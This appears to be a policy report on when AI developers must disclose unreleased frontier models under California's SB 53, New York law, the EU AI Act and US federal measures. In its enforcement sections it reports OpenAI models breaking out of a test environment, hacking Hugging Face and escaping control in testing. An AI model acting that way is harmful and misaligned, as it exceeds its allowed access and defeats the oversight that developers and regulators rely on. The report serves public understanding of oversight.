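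A smaller developer would have even less to report. A start-up with no revenue could raise enough money to train a model above 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research. It would not count as a large frontier developer, so neither state would require it to produce a framework, a summary of internal use or a disclosure statement. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers. Revenue is a poor test for such a company because it earns nothing from selling a model it keeps for itself.

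Giving a model to a single outside customer can count as deployment, because neither law sets a minimum number of users. A company that lets ten banks use a model to find flaws in their own software has deployed it and must publish a report, but it has not deployed the model if the banks are looking for flaws in the model itself. Many early-access programmes serve both purposes, since partners use the model for their own work and tell the developer what went wrong. The developer would have to decide which purpose was the main one, and neither law includes a test for this.

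It is also unclear who counts as a "third party". Both laws define affiliates, but use the term only to add up revenue, so a company that shares a model with its parent or a sister company could argue that it has not deployed the model. Government customers probably count as third parties. California makes an exception where SB 53 strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer, and a developer could redact details on national-security grounds. Without such a conflict, giving a model to a federal agency for the agency's own work seems to require at least a redacted public report.

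The duty to publish covers any "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so a company can't avoid it by keeping the old name. But neither law defines a substantial modification. A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the company sets its own standard and must then follow it. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they have no published standard to meet.

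The compute threshold provides a clearer test in some cases. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it without a report, because the model is below the threshold. The company then adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which also count towards the threshold and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The updated model is now a frontier model, so the company must publish a report before or when it releases the update, whatever name it gives the update.

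A company can also make a model more useful without changing its weights, for instance by connecting it to better tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. It is uncertain whether this produces a modified version of the model. Either way, a report is due only if the company offers the new version to outsiders, so a more capable version kept for its own staff does not require one.

### The first year of enforcement

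In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusations under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group argued that OpenAI's own safety framework required these safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified in the model's safety report when the extra safeguards applied.

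In September the Midas Project made a complaint more directly about disclosure. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest releases. Outside groups can spot this kind of omission because the framework and the transparency report are both public, but they cannot check whether a company has sent its quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, or what the summaries contain.

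The most serious case of the year happened during testing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved had not been released. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why the attack was not covered. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The clause on deception comes closest to fitting, but OpenAI could argue that the models had not deceived it, or that the attack did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

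California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway, and had subpoenaed OpenAI by the start of October. He sued the company on 16 November, relying on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but California does not appear to have sought or collected any under it yet.

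The investigation revealed information that SB 53's public reports had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions in testing. IBTimes UK notes that this figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about the incidents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

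New York has no compliance record yet, but it has begun to prepare. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California's Newsom administration published recommendations on 18 November for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. These are proposals for legislation, so SB 53's deadlines are unchanged for now.

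## The EU AI Act: notice at a compute threshold, full report at market entry

The European Union's AI Act requires two disclosures. A company notifies the European Commission that it is training a very large model, usually before training ends, and sends a detailed safety report months later, when it puts the model on the European market. California has no equivalent of the early notice.

The duties fall on "providers", meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have someone develop it for them, and place it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this includes companies based outside the EU. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in the EU therefore has the same duties as an American one, although the draft US rule would not have applied to the Chinese company.

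### When the notice is due

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A model below the compute threshold would also require a notice if it matched the most advanced models, because the condition concerns capabilities.

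Companies can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing resources in advance. This explanation appears in a recital (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explicitly allow for a notice to fall due before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft.

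In the earlier example of a 48-day run on 50,000 chips, the company estimates that it will use ten times the EU threshold. The two-week notice period therefore starts when the company settles the plan, and the notice could be due before training begins. Even if the company waited until it crossed the threshold, on the fifth day, it would have to notify the Commission by the nineteenth, with about four weeks of the run left.

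If a company's plans are still open, it is harder to say when it "knows." It might reserve chips for several experiments and decide later which one to scale up. A study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses a proposal to set the notification point at the moment when a company commits resources to pre-training. Article 52 doesn't set such a date, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could check one against contracts for chips.

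It is also hard to predict whether a run near the threshold will cross it. A company may expect to use 9 × 10^24 operations, but with the 30 per cent error the guidelines accept, the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total and could take the model over the threshold.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For most models an estimate of training compute is enough, and the company doesn't have to send test results. The company may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end when the Commission informs the company.

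The notice requirement may not cover models that a company doesn't intend to sell in Europe. The European Commission describes the notice as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", and a developer with no such plans could argue that it is not a provider of that model. The Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk without having received a notice, but only if it learns of the model some other way.

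Few companies will probably need to file. The drafters of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon no longer distinguish the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt many models but barely change the timing for the largest runs, because their developers know from the start that they will exceed either figure.

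### The Model Report

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk category, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's chapter for these models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats evaluation as something that continues throughout a model's life. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that signatories agree to assess risks during development and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. A signatory should therefore have test results well before release, but it doesn't have to send them to the AI Office as they come in.

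The Code requires two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and manages risk in general. The company must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model enters the market. The Model Report covers a particular model, including its test results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company must give the AI Office this report by the time it places the model on the market.

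The company may submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company submits an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, so the AI Office would have that conclusion on time even if the detail came later.

Suppose the company in the example settles its plan four weeks before training, has no Framework yet, and releases the model in Europe in week 24:

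| Time, counted from the start of pre-training | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks before | The company settles the plan and estimates its compute | Nothing yet |
| 2 weeks before | The notice falls due | The compute estimate |
| Day 5 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new |
| Week 2 | The Framework falls due | The company's general procedures, within five business days |
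| Week 7 | Pre-training ends | Nothing new |
| Week 12 | Staff begin using the model for real work | A Model Report only if internal use counts as market entry |
| Week 24 | The company releases the model | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| Week 27 | The permitted delay ends | The full Model Report at the latest |

The AI Office learns of this model six months before the public, but it may not receive a detailed account of the model's capabilities until the day customers get it. It could receive information sooner if there is a serious incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's deadlines as 2 to 15 days depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Kwon and Casper note that these duties apply throughout a model's life, including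 before release.

The Model Report also gives the AI Office some information about the company's plans. According to the passages that Pistillo quotes, a company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. It must also describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets, including other AI systems, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. A report on a released model could therefore reveal that the company is relying on a stronger, unreleased model. A rival would value this information more than most test scores because it concerns how fast the company will progress.

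The company has to update the report if it has reason to believe that new facts materially undermine its case for the model's safety, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. It must finish the update before releasing any deliberate change of this kind. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless, for instance, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Kwon and Casper object that the company itself decides which changes are material. The six-month rule limits that discretion, but only for models on the market.

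A company that hasn't signed the Code must show by other means how it complies with the Act. Under the guidelines, it should report its measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't identify a legal basis for requiring these reports without a request. Article 53 separately requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and computing resources and give it to the AI Office on request.

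### What rivals and the public can see

According to the European Commission, companies submit Frameworks and incident reports through the same confidential channel as notices and Model Reports. Under the Code, companies need to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Act also requires a public summary of the content used to train each model, which can interest copyright holders but gives rivals little idea of how capable the model is.

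The Act provides for one public record that could affect a race. Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. It sets no deadline for publishing the first list or adding a model, and doesn't specify what an entry must contain. The Commission's page for the article, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list. This is weak evidence that the Commission had not published one by then.

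A literal reading of Article 52(6) could put an unreleased model on the list. A model enters the category when it meets the condition, which in the example happens on the fifth day of training, and the paragraph doesn't limit the list to models on the market. But companies tend to treat the existence of an unannounced model as confidential, so the Commission could reasonably leave the model off until release. Rivals would then learn nothing from the list that they couldn't learn from the launch.

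Even an early entry would show rivals only that a company had a model above 10^25 FLOP, not whether the model used twice that amount or a hundred times as much. Rivals already assume that the leading companies are training models of that size. They would learn more from an entry for a newcomer, or for a company they believed had given up on large models.

### The dispute over internal use

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report in the example is due in week 12 instead of week 24, and the AI Office gets it before any customer gets the model. If it doesn't count, then until release the AI Office has to rely on the compute notice, the Framework and whatever else it can obtain. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR report which found that companies' best internal models were on average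 about two months ahead of the best public ones.

The argument that the Act covers internal use starts from its distinction between models and systems. A system is a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that let people use it. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place systems or general-purpose models on the market, and to companies that put systems into service. Article 3 defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". On this reading, a company that gives its engineers in Dublin a coding assistant built on an unreleased model has put a system into service, even though it has sold nothing.

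Under Recital 97, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The engineers' first use of the assistant would then make the Model Report due. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than reading "placing on the market" to cover internal use directly, which would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". He adds that a company's most useful internal models normally need tools and permissions, so few would fall outside the rule for lack of a system around them.

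The same recital exempts a company from the duties when it uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This suggests the legislators meant the exception for ordinary models, though a company could argue that few obligations are "relevant" to a model it uses only internally.

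The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code behind a company's products would be hard to call inessential. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. It is less clear whether a model that only helps design its successor is essential to any product or service customers receive.

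Companies that want to keep internal models outside the Act can rely on three research exemptions:

- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system enters the market or goes into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose".

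*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, interprets the first two exemptions as excluding research models that are not yet on the market. Both exemptions end at market entry, so this interpretation does little to settle whether they cover a model in daily internal use. The dispute is about whether such use counts as market entry.

The scientific exemption has no such time limit, so a company that uses a model only for AI research would have the most reason to invoke it. Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow because the words "specifically" and "sole" exclude a model that the company also uses for other work or plans to sell, and because another recital separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He draws that line by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled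 conditions as scientific and work to scale up production as product-oriented. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would then be scientific, while using a model to build a stronger commercial one would not.

The chemicals law is only one possible guide. Pistillo acknowledges that other scholars have drawn parallels with the EU's data protection law, which defines scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. Under that definition, a laboratory that automates its own AI research would have a much stronger claim to the exemption, but it would still have to show that research was the model's only purpose.

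Pistillo's case is strong for a model that European staff use in ordinary commercial work, but weaker for one that an American company uses only at home to develop its next model. Rivals may most want to know about that second kind. The definition of putting into service requires use "in the Union", so a company could try to avoid the Act by keeping the model out of its European offices. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the system's output, such as research results, but the AI Office would find this hard to detect. Relying on Recital 97 is also legally risky. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but don't let them override the articles, and Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as first making it available "on the Union market". The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can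 interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the AI Office treated companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

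Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information could shorten the delay between the compute notice and the Model Report. In the example, the AI Office knows about the model before training begins, so it could ask for test results in week 8 instead of waiting for the release in week 24. A company that considers its unreleased model outside the Act could refuse, and the dispute over internal use might then reach the Court of Justice. The Act does not require the Commission to announce its requests for information, so rivals might not learn of them.

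## US federal measures and bills of 2026: access and reports before release

Congress has not replaced the federal reporting requirement that ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can let the government test their models shortly before release. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory reports, some of which would be due while a model is still in internal use. The leading bill, as introduced, would also stop California and New York from enforcing their own disclosure laws.

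### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, in response to models such as Claude Mythos Preview that have strong hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development.

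The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government can also help choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

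A planned release to partners therefore triggers the government's access, and that release may come weeks or months before a public launch. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

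The order doesn't require a developer to tell anyone that a model exists. A company that keeps a model for its own staff has no partner release to plan, so the government has no 30-day window to examine it. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research might not qualify, even though it could do more to extend its developer's lead.

The agencies finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, and the threshold is classified, so outsiders have little evidence of how many models have gone through the process or how long the government had access to each one.

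Under this arrangement, the government learns about a model later than it would have under the 2023 order, but it could get better evidence. The Commerce Department would have read a company's own account of its tests, while the agencies can now test the model themselves. If several developers take part, the agencies can also rank their models by hacking ability. The order lets agencies share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and doesn't limit a developer to results for its own model. The confidentiality terms that the order requires for access would probably keep one company's scores from its rivals, but outsiders can't check this while the framework is unpublished.

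The order leaves California's SB 53 in place. NSA testing would not count as deployment under that law, but a release to partners for their own use would. Federal testers could therefore see a model up to 30 days before its developer had to publish anything.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

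The bill's text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A company's duties would depend on its finances over the previous 36 months:

- A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
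- A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

The bill would cover some companies that are exempt from the heavier duties in California's SB 53, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue. It would still not cover a laboratory that spent billions of dollars of investors' money but had almost no revenue.

| Disclosure | Who must make it | When it falls due | Who receives it |
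|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Large developers | A year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later; then every year | The Under Secretary, who publishes a list of the companies |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Same starting date; reviewed every year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public, except for some confidential deployments |
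| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary agrees to | The Under Secretary |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | The Under Secretary |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | A law enforcement agency |
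| Outside verifier's assessment | Verifiers of very large developers | At least every six months | The Under Secretary and the developer; a redacted version for the public |

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the verifiers' assessments. This would help states enforce the law but could put sensitive information about unreleased models in dozens of offices. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on sending the reports to those offices securely.

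#### What changes before release

The registration statement, like New York's, identifies companies, not models. A company doesn't have to file a report when it plans or starts a training run. The bill also repeats a flaw in Biden's order by defining a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold. A newcomer could argue that it isn't a frontier developer until its first run has passed 10^26 operations.

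The bill's duties on internal use are slightly stricter than California's. SB 53 covers only assessments that the company has already made, while the bill requires a summary of "an assessment" every three months, which suggests that the company must make one. The bill also requires a developer's framework to cover any decision about whether to use a model internally, whereas SB 53 covers only decisions to use it "extensively", a word it doesn't define. The company would have to consider the risks before staff began using the model, but it wouldn't have to tell the government when that use began.

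The FRONTIER Act would make a larger change to incident reporting. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt. The Act would drop that condition. If a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A loss of control during testing would also count, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

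One provision would delay public disclosure. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security" could hold back the transparency report until the first deployment without such obligations, though it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the confidential deployment. The partner programme that Trump's order encourages is the kind of deployment most likely to qualify. The public could therefore wait until general release for a report that SB 53 would require when the partners received the model.

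A developer could still redact its public reports to protect trade secrets, but it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. California's SB 53 only requires the developer to keep the full version on file.

#### Outside verifiers

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor would check whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from internal use, and could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

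The verifier must tell the Under Secretary within seven days if "emergent model capabilities", material changes to a model or other new information lead it to conclude that its last favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or internal use for up to 45 days, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a formal finding.

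These deadlines start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, rather than when the model gains the ability. The bill relies on the verifier's "ongoing" assessment to detect new capabilities, so a verifier that visits once a month could miss one for weeks. But the government could be warned about an unreleased model within days of someone recognising the danger, without waiting for a quarterly filing.

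The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each of the verifier's regular assessments within 30 days of receiving it, whether or not a model is being released. Officials could challenge excessive redactions. Since the assessments cover internal use, a rival might learn from the published version that a company has a model strong enough to need new safeguards. The seven-day reports would not have to be published.

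The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days, the duty could not begin until about eighteen months after enactment.

#### One model under the order and the bill

Suppose the bill is law and fully in force, and a very large developer begins using a new model internally on 4 January. The developer also takes part in the voluntary federal framework. Its verifier filed the last regular assessment on 15 December, and the developer sends its own summaries on the last day of each quarter.

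| Date | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Staff begin using the model | Nobody outside has to be told |
| 20 February | The verifier concludes that the model's hacking ability invalidates its last assessment | The Under Secretary, by 27 February |
| 31 March | The first quarter ends | The Under Secretary receives the company's summary of risks from internal use |
| 2 May | The 30-day access period begins | Federal testers, if the company offers the full period |
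| 1 June | Security partners receive the model in confidence | The Under Secretary receives the transparency report |
| 15 June | The verifier's next regular assessment falls due | The Under Secretary and the developer; the public gets a redacted version by 15 July |
| 1 September | The company releases the model to everyone | The public receives the transparency report |

The government receives its first report 54 days after internal use began. Without the verifier, the government would wait until 31 March, and the company's summary might not name the model. The public gets the transparency report three months after 1 June, when SB 53 would have required it. The redacted assessment in July might reveal the model sooner, depending on what the company removes.

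### Two other triggers

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give a developer seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, regardless of whether the model had been released or how much compute went into it. How early the warning comes depends on what counts as activity. If it includes a model breaking into a simulated network during a test, the developer would have to report it within a week of the test. If only harmful activity in real use counts, a developer could know of a dangerous ability for months without having to report it.

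Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter rule in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department could also ask for the model's code, training data and weights.

### Whether federal law would replace SB 53

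Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because it enacted the law in 2025. But the ban also covers enforcement, which would have little effect if every existing law survived.

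If the override worked as the sponsors intended, deployment would remain the main trigger for public disclosure, with the added exception for confidential releases, and states could no longer set an earlier one. For example, New York's DIGIT office could no longer use its rule-making power to require notice when a company begins using a new model internally.

The override could also leave a gap because it would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. For up to six months, a developer might have nowhere to report an incident that posed no immediate danger to life.

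Some state powers would survive. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which should include the nuisance and unfair-competition laws behind California's suit against OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, since section 9 concerns disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. The bill itself has no whistleblower protections, although the June draft did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

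Supporters of overriding state AI laws want one national rulebook. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, warned at a December panel that conflicting state rules could push smaller businesses out of some states. CCIA has estimated that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it rests on the group's own assumptions.

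The argument is weak for frontier disclosure. The heavier duties in California and New York fall only on large companies, and a company can reuse most of one state's report for the other because New York copied most of California's definitions.

At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed a broad override of state rules. He objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft had that time limit, but Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has none, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

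The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state ones. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission can override state law. SB 53 remains in force despite both measures.

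### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which has changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects and probably its content. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Companies would do much of that work with unreleased models, so development itself could trigger the new requirements. The new version's deadlines are not yet public.

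Trahan's summary of 19 November also replaces the override with a federal minimum standard. States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but it would override weaker ones. California could then argue that its public report on a partner release is more protective than a report kept inside the Commerce Department. A developer could answer that secrecy protects the public better because it gives the partners time to fix their systems before attackers learn what the model can do. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that the full text was still unreleased.

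Trump can veto any such bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to favour lighter rules. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need perhaps 31 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

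In September Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

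## How long models stay undisclosed: four cases from 2026

Without a federal law of this kind, outsiders mostly learn about an unreleased American model when its developer chooses to disclose it or someone leaks it. Four models from 2026 show how long that can take. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it. OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra nearly four weeks before releasing it. The press revealed a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after OpenAI had shelved it. OpenAI also published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts from a fourth model, which it had not released.

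### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February.

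Before the launch, Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, who tested it for hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR evaluated an early version in March and covers the model in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, published the system card and said it had offered access, for cybersecurity work only, to organisations that maintain important software.

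The interval from 24 February to 7 April is exactly six weeks, which Delaney and colleagues treat as a minimum. A rumour or press report could have reached a rival sooner.

During those six weeks, Anthropic's latest public risk report was out of date. The report, from February, discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and the system card describes Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over that model on many benchmarks. Anyone who relied on the report in March would have underestimated the company's best model, even if the report was accurate when Anthropic wrote it.

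The model's effects may have taken even longer to show. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Epoch thinks AI was finding many of the flaws. If so, rivals could judge the model from other companies' security notices only about four months after Anthropic's staff got it.

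### GPT-6 Astra

The date OpenAI's staff began using Astra is harder to establish. The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no start date. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a later page for business customers, puts the internal rollout "weeks before launch". But OpenAI paused some of Astra's training after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, so Astra was in training before the public heard of it.

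| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| After the July hack | Paused some of Astra's training for two weeks | Nothing yet about Astra |
| 6 August | Concluded in the evening that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability | Nothing until the next day |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra exists and may have reached the Critical level |
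| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Training has slowed, and why |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Nothing until 1 September |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | The rating and some test results |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | The system card |

"Critical" is the top level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded "last night", after several days of tests, that Astra had reached this level, so the public learned of it within about a day. Astra gained the ability earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much earlier.

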